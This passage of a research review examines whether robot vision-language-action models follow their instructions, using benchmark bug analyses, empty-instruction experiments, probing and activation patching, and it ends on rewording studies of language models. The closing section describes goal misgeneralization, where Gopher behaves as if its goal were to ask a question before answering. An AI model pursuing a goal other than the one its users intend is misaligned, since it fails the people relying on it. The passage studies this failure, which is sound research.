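A software fault may explain some earlier evidence that robots ignore language. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reported that success could fall to 0.0% on altered LIBERO tasks, and that models' outputs stayed the same under corrupted instructions. Chen and colleagues describe a fault in the benchmark's released code that could produce such results even with a robot that followed instructions perfectly.

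LIBERO defines each task in a text file that contains the instruction and the success condition. LIBERO-PRO puts the new instructions for its reworded and changed tasks inside these files, but the released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still had the original wording. The robot therefore received the original instruction while the simulator scored the new task. The benchmark's maintainers have acknowledged the problem.

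Suppose the file is named "put the bowl on the plate" but contains the instruction "put the bowl on the stove". A robot that is given the file name as its instruction and follows it will put the bowl on the plate and fail. On video, it will appear to have ignored a request to use the stove.

In the rewording test, the fault has the opposite effect. The robot is given the canonical wording every time, so it looks robust to rewordings it never received. This may help explain why Watts and Cui describe LIBERO-PRO as showing that rewording does not reduce accuracy.

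The fault affects any score for a reworded or changed task that came from the uncorrected code. It doesn't affect LIBERO-PRO's tests that move objects or change their appearance, because those keep the original instruction. Chen and colleagues found the fault in the released code, but that doesn't establish whether it affected the runs that Zhou and colleagues reported. Their claim about corrupted instructions should carry little weight until someone repeats those runs with code that gives the model the new instructions.

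Chen and colleagues changed the code to read the instruction from inside the file and ran each test 500 times:

| Suite | π0.5, canonical | π0.5, reworded | π0.5, changed task | GR00T, canonical | GR00T, reworded | GR00T, changed task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 53.0% | 93.6% | 88.8% | 51.4% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 11.0% | 95.6% | 97.6% | 9.0% |
| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 21.2% | 94.2% | 93.8% | 10.0% |
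| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 17.0% | 89.0% | 88.4% | 10.2% |

In the corrected results, both models still handled LIBERO-PRO's rewordings well. Those rewordings are probably milder than the ones in LIBERO-Para, where π0.5 did much worse. Both models still did much worse when the task changed, but they scored well above zero, especially on LIBERO-Spatial. These results support the claim that the models often fail to follow a new instruction, but not the claim that they ignore language altogether.

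A low score could also mean that the new tasks were impossible. To check this for LIBERO-Object, Chen and colleagues wrote a script that reads the object's name from the delivered instruction, gets its exact position from the simulator, and moves it. The script succeeded in 90 of 100 runs, while π0.5 succeeded in 11.0% of runs on the same tasks. So the instructions were being delivered, and most of the tasks were possible. But the script needs no vision or training, so its success doesn't show that π0.5 had the necessary abilities.

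The other experiments with changed instructions don't seem to have this fault. π0 touched the requested object in 70.9% of CF-Spatial runs, which would be unlikely if it hadn't received the new instruction. In the test by Jiang and colleagues, π0.5's success with the usual object fell from 98.2% to 69.5%, but it should have stayed near 98.2% if the model had still received the original noun.

### When the scene dominates and when the words do

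The training data helps explain why behavior differs so much between suites. As Chen and colleagues point out, either the instruction or the scene is enough to identify the task in LIBERO-Spatial, LIBERO-Object and LIBERO-Long. The two cues never conflict in the demonstrations, so training doesn't establish which one the model should follow when they do.

When an instruction asks for a different task from the one learned in that scene, whether the instruction or the scene determines the robot's behavior depends partly on the model. OpenVLA-OFT and π0 both learned from LIBERO demonstrations, but OpenVLA-OFT touched the requested object in 6.8% of CF-Spatial runs and π0 in 70.9%.

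In LIBERO-Goal, a policy has to use the instruction, so a misleading one is more likely to make it attempt another demonstrated task than the original. Among the labeled π0.5 runs, 44 of 120 in LIBERO-Goal switched to another demonstrated task, compared with 2 of 72 in LIBERO-Long, where 56 kept to the original. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the instruction with an unrelated sentence, π0.5's success on the original task fell to 11.7% in LIBERO-Goal but stayed between 64.9% and 78.6% in the other three suites.

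The same reasoning applies to individual words. Every LIBERO-Spatial instruction tells the robot to put a black bowl on a plate, and only the description of the bowl's location varies. A policy can therefore learn every task in the suite without using the object's name or the destination. When Chen and colleagues changed the destination, π0.5 kept to the original placement in all 30 runs. When they changed the object, it kept to the original behavior in 24 of 30 runs.

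This version of π0.5 had also trained on LIBERO-Goal, where it succeeded in 96.4% of runs with canonical instructions. It couldn't have done that without responding differently to "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate". So a general inability to tell destinations apart is a poor explanation for its behavior in LIBERO-Spatial. But it might have learned to recognize the Goal instructions as whole sentences, without learning what the destination word means on its own.

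## Experiments with missing or meaningless instructions

An empty instruction names no task, so what a robot does next comes from its training, the scene and chance. Jang and colleagues measured this in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen, where all ten tasks are possible from every starting state. They ran six models from the same 200 starting states, 20 for each task. They changed only the text, keeping the random seeds and the positions of the stove, cabinet and rack the same.

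They capped each run at 300 steps and sorted it into one of four categories: completion of any task, attempt, motion without contact, or no start. Touching the table doesn't count as an attempt. A run without an attempt counts as motion without contact if the hand moves at least 5 centimeters, and as no start otherwise. This threshold separates the two clearly because an arm held in place shifts by a few millimeters at most, while reaching for an object takes tens of centimeters.

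### What the robots did without an instruction

Every model moved in every run. Five of the six often completed a task:

| Model | Completed any task | Completed the task paired with the starting state | Most frequent tasks, in 200 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 94.0% | 9.0% | Bowl on plate (119), bowl on stove (28) |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned by the researchers | 63.0% | 6.5% | Wine bottle on rack (52), stove on (45) |
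| Evo-1 | 56.5% | 5.0% | Bowl on plate (70), bowl on cabinet (14) |
| GR00T N1.7, NVIDIA's version | 43.5% | 3.0% | Bowl on cabinet (45), stove on (15) |
| Fast-WAM | 30.5% | 2.5% | Bowl on plate (53) |
| SmolVLA | 2.5% | 0.0% | Stove on (5) |

A system's default task is the one it carries out when its instruction is empty or meaningless. SmolVLA moved toward a default task but did not finish it, touching the stove first in 198 of 200 runs.

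The second column of percentages is close to a tenth of the first, as we would expect if the starting state didn't affect which task the robot chose. Each task supplies a tenth of the starting states, so a robot that ignores them will do the paired task in about a tenth of its completions. For π0.5, the expected figure is 9.4% and the observed figure was 9.0%.

By the same arithmetic, a robot that completes the same default task every time scores 10% on LIBERO-Goal. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) reports empty-instruction success of 12.0% for OpenVLA-OFT, 10.0% for X-VLA and 6.0% for π0.5. Fang and colleagues report 10.0% for OpenVLA-OFT and 10.2% for π0.5. A robot that competently does the wrong task would get about the same scores, even though they look like near-total failure. A score of zero is more informative. Ide and colleagues found that neither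 π0 nor SmolVLA ever completed the paired task in 500 runs with an empty instruction, so these models probably complete few tasks of any kind without an instruction.

### How fixed the default is

π0.5 completed a task in 188 runs, and 147 of those were one of just two tasks. Its preference weakened when the text was meaningless instead of missing. Putting the bowl on the plate made up 63% of its completions with an empty instruction, 55% with "do something" and 40% with "xxx".

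Jang and colleagues conclude that each model's most frequent task is the same for all three inputs. Evo-1 is a narrow exception. With an empty instruction, it put the bowl on the plate 70 times and on the stove 12 times, but with "do something", it put the bowl on the plate 41 times and on the stove 42 times. Text that names no task can therefore still affect which task a model performs.

When the researchers reran the GR00T models from the same starting state with different random seeds, the outcome was the same only 47% to 65% of the time. A model's default behavior is therefore better described by how often each outcome occurs than by a single fixed response.

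The frequencies may come partly from the training data. Lian and colleagues argue that a model without usable language follows a preference learned from the statistics of its dataset. All ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks involve putting a bowl on a plate, and π0.5 and Evo-1, which trained on all four suites, favor that action. NVIDIA's GR00T trained only on LIBERO-Goal and favors the cabinet. But the last stage of training for the researchers' own GR00T used exactly 20 demonstrations of each LIBERO-Goal task, and the model still favored two of them, so the number of demonstrations in that stage can't explain its preference.

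A model trained with a visual cue to the task doesn't necessarily use that cue when the instruction is unreadable. Xie and Alanwar fine-tuned OpenVLA with a small square in one corner of every image, and the square's color identified the task. When the instruction was unreadable, the model did the task the square indicated in only 7% to 8% of runs, compared with 3% to 6% for a model trained without squares.

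### Absent objects and impossible actions

An instruction can also be readable but impossible to carry out. Jang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned GR00T instructions about objects that weren't in the kitchen, such as "pick up the banana and put it in the sink". The model never stayed still, and it completed one of the ten kitchen tasks in 63.5% of runs. They also gave both GR00T models instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". The fine-tuned model completed a kitchen task in 61.0% of these runs and NVIDIA's in 73.0%.

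These models do respond to language. When given the instruction for another of the ten tasks, they completed that task in 92.0% and 96.0% of runs, compared with 3.0% and 5.0% from the same starting states with an empty instruction.

Adding "if no task is given do not move" before the text never kept the robot still with any of the six models, though it changed which unrequested task five of them did. When the same sentence came before ordinary instructions, SmolVLA's success rate fell from 75.5% to 1.0%.

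The researchers also trained three versions of GR00T to hold still when the text was empty, neutral or random. These versions completed no task in 1,800 runs with an empty instruction, "do something" or "xxx". When the instruction named an absent object, they completed a task in 66% to 70% of runs. Each instruction naming an absent object also produced a similar pattern of outcomes in all three versions and in the fine-tuned GR00T without this training. A request for a banana therefore affects the robot differently from no instruction. It gets the robot to act, and its words seem to influence which task the robot does.

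### Degrading the instruction step by step

Xie and Alanwar had already recorded which task a robot completed as its instruction became less readable. They began each run in one task's starting state but gave the robot the instruction for another task in the same scene. On LIBERO-Goal, they ran each model 450 times at each of six readability levels. A run ended as soon as the robot completed any task.

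| Instruction | OpenVLA-OFT did the named task | π0.5 did the named task |
|---|---|---|
| Original sentence | 97% | 97% |
| Paraphrase | 97% | 96% |
| Content words only | 74% | 82% |
| 30% of words deleted | 67% | 77% |
| Gibberish or empty | 10% to 13% | 7% to 12% |

In the runs behind the last row, OpenVLA-OFT defaulted to turning on the stove or putting the bowl on it, and it did the named task only when that was its default. Each task was named in a tenth of the runs, so a robot that always did the same task would again score 10%. The last row therefore doesn't show that the model still understood some of the instructions.

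In LIBERO-Object, where the layout predicts the task, OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded in 97% to 100% of runs when the instruction for the scene's usual task was unreadable. The robot's default behavior in these runs was the task the person wanted, so it would look competent even if it understood none of the instruction.

Results for empty instructions also need careful interpretation, because π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-Object varies widely between studies. Grant and colleagues measured 22.0% and Fang and colleagues 56.6%, while Xie and Alanwar report 62% to 72% for gibberish and empty instructions. The studies may have used different model versions or given the model different text. For example, Jang and colleagues note that one software package replaces an empty GR00T instruction with "Perform the task."

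### A parsing failure can look like a wrong goal

Suppose a robot is told "switch on the hot plate" and instead competently puts the bowl on top of the cabinet. This would probably count as goal misgeneralization under Langosco and colleagues' definition. But if the robot also puts the bowl there when it gets no instruction, it may have failed to parse the phrase and fallen back on its default behavior. Competently doing the wrong task is therefore not evidence against a parsing failure.

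Comparing the reworded instruction with an empty one could help separate the cases. The test would run both from the same starting states and record the first task completed. If the words had no effect on the choice of task, the two sets of outcomes should be similar. If the wording selected the task, the outcomes should differ from those with the empty instruction and vary systematically between phrases.

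The table illustrates this with invented counts for a robot that puts the bowl on the cabinet by default. Each column has 100 runs.

| First task completed | Empty instruction | "Hot plate", if the robot falls back | "Hot plate", if the words select the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl on cabinet | 60 | 57 | 8 |
| Bowl on plate | 10 | 12 | 66 |
| Stove on | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Any other task | 15 | 14 | 10 |
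| None | 10 | 11 | 10 |

The stove comes on in 6 runs in both cases, so the success rate can't distinguish them. A simple way to compare them is by their overlap with the empty-instruction column, which is the sum of the smaller of the two counts in each row. The overlap is 96 for the fallback and 43 for the word-driven choice. Two independent sets of 100 runs with the empty instruction's frequencies would overlap by about 91 on average, so 96 is consistent with the default and 43 is not.

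Even with the same empty instruction, two runs from the same starting state often end differently, so it would be a mistake to expect outcomes to match for every starting state. Repeating the empty instruction with new random seeds would show how much agreement to expect.

A second rewording would show whether the effect depends on the words. Suppose, again with invented counts, that the robot puts the bowl on the cabinet in 59 of 100 runs when told to "switch on the cooktop", and on the plate in 66 of 100 runs when the instruction says "hot plate". This robot would be falling back on its default for the first phrase and responding to the words of the second. If the difference persisted with new seeds, it would be wrong to give all the robot's failures a single label.

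### Limits of the comparison

If the robot's behavior matches the default, that shows only that the words didn't affect its choice of task. The robot may have failed to parse them, or it may have parsed them and lost the information before choosing a movement. If its behavior varies with the words, the robot used them at least in part, but that doesn't show that its target is tied to the wording, because it could still have misread "hot plate" as "plate".

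The phrase also has to suit the robot. "Hot plate" would be a poor choice for π0.5, which puts the bowl on the plate by default, because a lookup based on shared words would select the same task. NVIDIA's GR00T would be a better subject, since it usually puts the bowl on the cabinet.

Two neutral words sharply lowered SmolVLA's success on LIBERO-Goal, but Ide and colleagues didn't record what it did instead. SmolVLA rarely finishes any task without a usable instruction, so its fallback would look like clumsy or incomplete movement. The comparison would therefore need to include the first object touched and the runs with no contact, as well as completed tasks. These measures also vary with the instruction text. SmolVLA touched nothing in 153 of 200 runs with "do something", but in only 1 run with an empty instruction.

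A quicker test could use the first movements that a model plans. Jang and colleagues measured the distance between the movements planned for a given instruction and for an empty one, using the same image and random seed. They also measured how much the plans for a single instruction varied with the seed, and set a threshold above 95% of those differences. For the fine-tuned GR00T, the threshold was 1.179, and the median distance was 0.175 for "xxx" and 2.670 for the original instructions. A reworded instruction with a distance below the threshold would have had little detectable effect on the robot's first movements, compared with an empty one.

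This test has to happen at the start, because by step 75 the robot was already committed to a task and the plans for different original instructions were usually within the threshold of one another. The test also can't distinguish a robot that understood a request for its default task from one that understood nothing. For π0.5, 22.0% of the original instructions fell below its threshold, mostly from three tasks that included its default.

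### What existing studies leave open

None of these studies reports the full comparison, so its value for diagnosing rewording failures is inferred. Jang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned GR00T models on paraphrases but reported only success rates. The paraphrases were also mild, such as "switch the stove on".

Chen and colleagues recorded which task π0.5 did after changed instructions, but not after an empty one. In 45 LIBERO-Goal runs, π0.5 switched to another demonstrated task. A score based on shared words ranked that task first of the ten in 22 of those runs, compared with the four or five expected from random ranking. This suggests that the words influenced the choice, although some of the switches could still have been to π0.5's default task.

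The study by Xie and Alanwar comes closest, because it recorded which task the model completed first, both with paraphrased instructions and with empty ones. OpenVLA-OFT failed to do the named task in only about 14 of 450 paraphrase runs, too few to reveal much of a pattern. It failed in about 150 runs when the researchers deleted 30% of the words. Comparing the tasks it completed in those runs with what it does by default when the instruction is empty would show how often a partly readable instruction has the same effect as none.

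## Evidence from inside the model

A video of the robot can't show whether any part of the network identified "switch on the hot plate" as a request to turn on the stove. To find out, researchers examine activations, the numbers that a network computes between its inputs and its output. They have two main tools. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from the activations. In an internal intervention, researchers replace or remove some activations during a run and observe how the behavior changes.

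### Readable information and used information

A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the rest of the network uses it. Suppose a lookup policy represents each instruction by two numbers, the first for the task and the second for the style of wording, and follows whichever demonstrated instruction is nearest to the new one. The demonstrated instructions "turn on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate" are at (0, 0) and (4, 5), and the new instruction, "switch on the hot plate", is at (0, 6). A probe that reads only the first number correctly identifies the task as turning on the stove. But the policy uses both numbers to measure distance. The new instruction is 6 away from the stove instruction and √(4² + 1²), or about 4.1, away from the plate instruction, so the robot puts the bowl on the plate.

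One way to check whether a network uses what a probe reads is to delete it. Grant and colleagues do this with probes that predict a robot's movements. If h is the list of activations and u is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − (u · h)u

If the behavior changes, the network was using something along that direction. The information may still matter if the behavior stays the same, because the network may hold a second copy elsewhere.

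Replacing the activations in one part of a network with those from another run shows whether that part can control behavior. It shows much less about what the original activations contained, because the replacement overwrites them.

### The named target can be readable while the arm goes elsewhere

When Jiang and colleagues changed the object names in instructions, robots mostly went for the usual grocery item. For each of the test's 96 combinations of scene and target (60 simulated and 36 real), they averaged the model's activations at the positions of the instruction's words. From these averages, one linear probe predicted which object the instruction named, and another predicted which scene the robot was in. Both probes were almost perfectly accurate for π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, before and after fine-tuning.

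This test is easy to pass, though, because all the instructions use one template and differ only in the object's name. A probe could succeed by telling apart the strings "milk" and "ketchup", even if the network never connected either word with an object on the table. The probe might do just as well with an invented word. A better test for rewording would be to train the probe on canonical instructions such as "turn on the stove" and then apply it to "switch on the hot plate".

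*Beyond Linear Decodability* (2026) uses a more demanding probe to compare a model that follows instructions with one that doesn't. The probe must distinguish small image patches that show the named object from those that show other candidates. The image stays the same while the instruction changes, so the probe can succeed only if the instruction changes how the network represents the objects.

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether the new name affected the planned movement. A VLA's last layer has a readout that turns activations into a movement. They applied the same readout to earlier layers and measured the distance from the movement planned under the original instruction:

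D = (1/d) ‖â_new − â_orig‖²

Here â_new and â_orig are the two planned movements, and d is the number of values in each. Naming an absent object generally changed the plan least, naming another visible object changed it more, and a random sentence changed it most. So the new name did reach the part of the model that produces movements. But D measures only the size of the change, so a shift toward the milk and an equal shift away from it give the same value. The measurements also come from only one successful run per model.

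Attention weights determine how much each position in the network takes from the others. By a measure based on these weights, the instruction's words supplied 25.6% to 27.9% of what π0.5's action-producing part received on LIBERO and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 18.5% to 23.4% on LIBERO and 13.5% on the real robot. Jiang and colleagues call this contribution weak.

The words can still decide the target even if their share is small. Choosing among six objects takes at most log2(6), or about 2.6 bits, while guiding the hand requires continuous detail from the camera. In π0.5, the words' share also stayed within a narrow range on LIBERO, although the model depends heavily on the words in LIBERO-Goal and much less in the other suites. Activations at image positions may also already include information from the words, which this measure would attribute to the image.

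In one example, the instruction changed from tomato sauce to BBQ sauce. The attention from the target's name stayed on the tomato sauce in the image, and the robot grasped the tomato sauce. This is a single case, and the two names share the word "sauce".

The comparison of π0.5 before and after fine-tuning is more informative. Jiang and colleagues reduced the activations at the instruction's words to 12 components and calculated how much of each component's variation only the scene or only the target could explain:

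U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T

U_target = R²_ST − R²_S

R²_S is the share of variation the scene explains, R²_T is the share the target explains, and R²_ST is the share both explain together. After fine-tuning, U_scene was higher and U_target was lower for all 12 components at every analyzed layer from the second onward.

This helps explain how a probe can still read the target while the scene determines the behavior. The probe can give a large weight to a weak signal, but imitation training does little to make the rest of the network do the same when the scene already predicts the movement.

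### Activations that match the wrong task

Chen and colleagues instead looked for signs of the task the robot carried out, using the 45 LIBERO-Goal runs in which π0.5 had switched to another demonstrated task. π0.5's action-producing part reads a cache of activations that the vision-language part computes from the image and the words. For each run, they kept the image fixed and computed the cache for the changed instruction and for each of the ten canonical instructions. They ranked the ten by how similar their caches were to the changed instruction's.

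The task the robot carried out ranked first in 34 of the 45 runs and in the top three in 43. Ranking by shared words alone put it first in only 22, so the cache predicted the robot's mistake better. In a control that mixed scenes, that task ranked first in only 7 runs.

This suggests that the vision-language part had already moved toward the wrong task before the action-producing part ran. But the changed instructions generally described tasks outside the ten demonstrated ones, so although the ranking shows which demonstrated task the cache most resembled, it can't show whether the cache also contained the requested one.

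Next, Chen and colleagues tested whether the cache controls where the arm goes. They used all 50 ordered pairs of LIBERO-Object tasks in which the second task's target also appeared in the first task's scene. The robot began the first task with its usual instruction, but every time it planned a movement, they replaced the cache with one from the start of the second task. For GR00T N1.7, they replaced the equivalent activations.

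| Result in 200 runs | π0.5 | GR00T N1.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Hand ended nearer the second task's object | 109 | 121 |
| The same, in control runs with the original activations | 0 | 0 |
| Completed the first task | 0 | 0 |
| Completed the second task | 0 | 0 |

In the control runs, both models completed the first task every time. With the replaced activations, the robot never finished either task. The replaced activations therefore have a strong effect on the arm, but the test can't attribute that effect to the words, because the activations also contain an image of the second task's scene. That image never updates, so the robot is acting on outdated visual information from a different scene, and its failures are unsurprising.

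The old picture may also explain which runs changed course. In 46 of the 50 pairs, either all four of π0.5's runs ended nearer the new object or none did. In 19 pairs, none of GR00T's runs ended nearer the new object, and in 14 of those, none of π0.5's did either. One would expect both results if the arm went to the object's position in the old picture, which is close to its real position in some pairs and far from it in others.

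A narrower test kept the image fixed. For the 45 LIBERO-Goal runs, Chen and colleagues inserted the final-layer cache for each canonical instruction while π0.5 planned a single movement. The resulting change pointed more toward the demonstration of the inserted task (average cosine 0.44) than toward demonstrations of the other tasks (0.18), where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. In recorded images from a real robot arm, replacing only the instruction's contribution redirected the planned movement in about three quarters of 48 pairs, compared with about a fifth when replacing only the image's contribution. These tests show more clearly that the words can influence the target, but they cover only planned movements, not whole runs.

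### Does the meaning of a reworded instruction survive?

The tests so far changed the requested task, whereas *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models*, by Yin and Zhang, examines instructions that change only the wording. It concludes that the model retains the task correctly but the part that produces actions mishandles it. The three experiments supporting this conclusion differ greatly in strength.

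**The nearest canonical instruction.** Using 100 starting images from LIBERO-Goal, Yin and Zhang compared the movement that a model plans for a reworded instruction with the movements it plans for all ten canonical instructions. Their score is the share of cases in which the closest one belongs to the right task:

Retrieval@1 = (1/M) Σ_n 1[argmin_j D(a_n, c_{n,j}) = y_n]

M is the number of cases. For case n, a_n is the movement planned for the reworded instruction, c_{n,j} is the movement planned for canonical instruction j with the same image, and y_n is the correct task. D is the distance between the two movements after normalization. The bracketed term is 1 if true and 0 otherwise. Random guessing would score 10%. The table also gives success rates on the same ten tasks.

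| Model | Nearest instruction is the right one | Success, canonical | Success, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLA-Adapter | 67.5% | 94% | 56% |
| SmolVLA | 51.6% | 92% | 7% |
| π0.5 | 94.1% | 96% | 90% |

All three scores are well above chance, so rewording can't usually have erased the task. But the scores average over successful and failed runs. For VLA-Adapter and π0.5, the score is only slightly higher than the success rate with rewordings, so the right plans could come mostly from runs that succeed, while the failed runs start with the wrong plan. Yin and Zhang caution that the averages don't imply perfect comprehension in every failed run.

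SmolVLA is the exception. It succeeded in only 7% of runs, so many of its failures probably began with a plan that was closest to the right task, although the closest of ten plans may not be very close to it.

The rewordings in this test are also mild. Phrases such as "switch the stove on" and "place the bottle of wine atop the cabinet" keep the objects recognizable by name, so the scores provide little evidence about a rewording like "hot plate".

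**Replacing reworded features with canonical ones.** VLA-Adapter passes the image and instruction through a language model called Qwen, which changes little during robot training. A separate policy with 24 blocks turns Qwen's output into movements. Yin and Zhang ran the robot with a reworded instruction but replaced the Qwen features entering the last block with those from a matching run with the canonical instruction. They measured the effect as

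recovery = 1 − d(patched, canonical) / d(reworded, canonical)

where d is the distance between planned movements and "patched" refers to the run with replaced features. The replacement recovered 96.8% of the difference and raised success from 60% to 96%.

This doesn't prove Yin and Zhang's claim that the correct task information survives the language model, because the correct information came from the canonical run. Inserting it is like giving the robot the canonical instruction already processed by Qwen. The repair could have worked just as well if the reworded features had contained nothing useful. For example, the robot that can't read Finnish would also do the right task if it received the features of the English translation.

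When Yin and Zhang inserted features from a different task, the planned movement shifted toward that task. This confirms that the last block acts on whatever task it receives, and that the later stages work when they get familiar features. Poor motor control is therefore not the main cause of these failures.

In the other two models, no single layer had this much control. The best replacement recovered 10.5% of the difference in SmolVLA and 31.3% in π0.5.

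**Removing the effect of wording.** The third experiment is stronger evidence. Yin and Zhang used eight of the ten tasks to find 32 directions in Qwen's features that consistently separate canonical instructions from rewordings. They then removed those directions from the features of the two remaining tasks, and repeated this with different pairs of tasks held out. If the directions u_i are perpendicular and have length 1, the edited features are

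h′ = h − Σ_i (u_i · h)u_i

Removing the wording directions reduced the gap between the movements planned for reworded and canonical instructions from 0.4361 to 0.2282. Removing 32 random directions instead left the gap at 0.4386. In 20 full runs, removing the wording directions raised success from 55% to 90%.

This edit adds nothing from a canonical run of the tested task. It is also a fixed operation that doesn't depend on which of the two held-out tasks the person wants. Such an operation can't create information about the task T:

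I(T; h′) ≤ I(T; h)

Here I measures how much information the features contain about the task. If the robot does the right task with the edited features, the original features must already have contained the information it needed. In the two-number example, the same kind of edit sets the second number to zero for every instruction. "Switch on the hot plate" then matches the stove instruction exactly and is 4 away from the plate instruction.

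The main weakness is the small sample. The success rates correspond to 11 of 20 runs without the edit and 18 of 20 with it. If the two sets of runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 3% of the time. The true success rate could plausibly be between 34% and 74% without the edit and between 70% and 97% with it. Yin and Zhang report how removing random directions affected planned movements, but not how it affected success. The experiment also covers just one model, and the edit closed only about half of the gap in planned movements.

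A larger experiment showed Qwen the same dummy image every time, while the policy still got the real camera view by another route. Across all 4,092 LIBERO-Para rewordings, success rose from 46.8% to 61.6%. Using an ordinary photograph instead of the dummy image raised success by 7.2 points.

A fixed image gives no hint about the task, so the improvement must come from better use of the words. The result shows that VLA-Adapter can work out the task from many rewordings on which it normally fails. Evidence of that ability is close to what was missing from the stove test, where it was unclear whether the robot could interpret the new phrase at all. The result doesn't show that the original features contained the right task, because Qwen computes new features in these runs.

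### Comparing successful and failed runs

Averages over all runs can hide what goes wrong in the failures. In *Decodable Targets but Incorrect Actions*, An and Ha (2026) separated failed runs from successful ones. They trained GR00T N1.7 to put red, green and blue cubes in a box in the order given by the instruction. The demonstrations covered every order except red-green-blue. The only demonstrated order that began with red was red-blue-green, so the instruction to put green after red conflicted with a sequence the model had seen in training.

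The robot succeeded in 65% of runs with the new order, compared with an average of 86.6% for the demonstrated orders. In 20% of runs with the new order, it put the blue cube in second. The experiment shows what can happen inside a network when the robot chooses the wrong object, but it doesn't test rewording, because the instructions all followed the same template.

For the internal analysis, An and Ha used an earlier version of the model and saved 19 moments just after the red cube went into the box. When the instruction specified green next, a probe on the vision-language part of the model predicted "green" in all 19, including the five after which the robot wrongly chose blue. When the researchers changed the instruction to specify blue next, the probe was right in only 14 of 19. All its errors came when the correct answer was blue, so it may have been biased toward green, which would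 make the perfect score weaker evidence.

They also measured how much the two instructions changed the activations at each moment:

D_rel = ‖h_green − h_blue‖ / max(‖h_green‖, ‖h_blue‖)

An and Ha found no detectable difference between successful and failed runs in the layers that prepare language and images for the action-producing part. Within the action-producing part, the two instructions led to more similar activations in the failed runs than in the successful ones. At its last block, D_rel averaged 0.148 in the seven failures and 0.219 in the twelve successes. This fits a fault late in the network, although An and Ha couldn't identify where the difference first arose.

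The result may not be robust. With a later version of the model, the difference was in the same direction but could have been due to chance. The difference was also hard to separate from the layout of the cubes, because D_rel was strongly correlated with the distance between the green and blue cubes. When the cubes are close together, reaching for either one takes a similar movement, so the activations may be similar too.

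An and Ha then replaced activations from the green-next instruction with those from the blue-next instruction at different depths. They scored the resulting shift toward the blue-next movement from 0 (no shift) to 1 (a full shift). At block 26 of 32, the average shift was 0.83 in runs where the robot had correctly chosen green and 0.74 in runs where it had chosen blue. Late activations strongly controlled the movement in both groups, so this result doesn't explain why some runs failed. The study covers only one model, with one training run per setting.

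### Where the fault lies

Kim and colleagues concluded from the paths of failed runs that rewording disrupts task identification. Yin and Zhang concluded that the model still retains which task it was given. Both can be right, because "identifying the task" can mean representing it somewhere in the network or selecting it for action. In the two-number example, the first number correctly indicates the stove, but the robot still goes to the plate. Measuring the path of the robot's hand would show only that it went to the plate.

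The studies also used different rewordings. π0.5's planned movement was closest to the wrong task in about 6% of Yin and Zhang's cases. LIBERO-Para often replaces object names, and far failures made up 26.2% of π0.5's runs there. The model may retain the task after "switch the stove on" but lose it after "switch on the hot plate". Removing the wording directions only in failed runs with a new object name would test this.

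Researchers disagree more substantially about which part of the network causes the failure. Yin and Zhang blame the action-producing part, but their strongest evidence comes from VLA-Adapter, whose language model changes little during robot training. Chen and colleagues found that π0.5's cache already resembled the wrong task before the action-producing part used it. They tested a version of π0.5 in which fine-tuning had changed the whole network, so the vision-language part could have learned the wrong associations itself. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* also cites work that fine-tuned one region of a network at a time and found, in five architectures, that adaptation to changed instructions occurred in the language part.

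*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) finds that π0.5's internal representations stay stable under several kinds of changes to the instruction, and even when it is missing. A model that understands a paraphrase should represent it much like the original, but so should a model that mostly ignores the words, so stability alone can't settle the disagreement. Stability without an instruction better fits a model that mostly ignores the words.

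Where the failure occurs in the network helps distinguish a parsing failure from a target keyed to wording. If Qwen's features contain the right task but the policy responds to the style of wording, then part of the network has interpreted the request and the target is keyed to wording. The direction-removal experiment supports this account for VLA-Adapter, though with only 20 full runs. No comparable experiment has shown whether the right task is still present in π0.5 when it fails after a rewording.

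## Rewording experiments on language models

When a robot misreads "switch on the hot plate", it may leave a bowl on the wrong surface, and in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen a computer can compare the outcome with ten known tasks. A language model produces only text, so there is no moved object to show which task it took on, and there is no fixed list of goals it might have been pursuing. A polite reply to a complaint could come from a model that aims to solve the customer's problem, to please the customer, or to continue a familiar kind of document. Fluency can also hide a parsing failure, because a language model that can't make sense of a request can still write a good paragraph about something close to it, whereas a robot without a usable target may wave its arm about.

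### "What's 6?"

In 2022, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher a prompt with ten sample dialogues. In each, a user asked for the value of an expression with exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for both values before it answered. The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns. Gopher asked the right questions when there were one or three unknowns, but it also asked a question when there were none. When the user wanted the value of 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?", and after the user replied "6", it gave the answer 8.

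The researchers called this goal misgeneralization because Gopher could do the arithmetic but behaved as if its goal was to ask at least one question before answering. All ten sample dialogues were consistent with both that goal and the intended one of asking only for missing values. The prompt also told Gopher to give the answer once it knew all the variables.

If Gopher's question about 6 was a parsing failure, Gopher more plausibly misread the whole prompt than mistook 6 for a variable. It asked only about g in −1 + g, so it could tell numbers from variables, and a model that took numbers for unknowns should also have asked about the 2. The sample dialogues are part of the instruction, and every one of them includes questions. A person who learned an office procedure from ten such examples might also conclude that the questions were compulsory. On this account, Gopher misread what the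 user wanted and then competently did what it thought the user wanted, and the dialogue alone can't rule that out.

### Errors in the scoring

Before looking for a misreading or a wrong goal, researchers need to know that the answers really changed. LIBERO's simulator registers whether the stove is on, but text answers have to be scored by a rule or a judge, and either can give different scores to answers that differ only in wording.

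Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Flaw or Artifact?* that most of the apparent sensitivity of language models to rewording came from how their answers were scored. They tested seven models on six sets of questions, with 12 prompt templates for each, and compared the usual automatic scoring rules with a language-model judge that checked whether an answer meant the same as the correct one. On one set of science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 had a standard deviation across templates of 28 points under the usual rules and 0.5 points under the judge.

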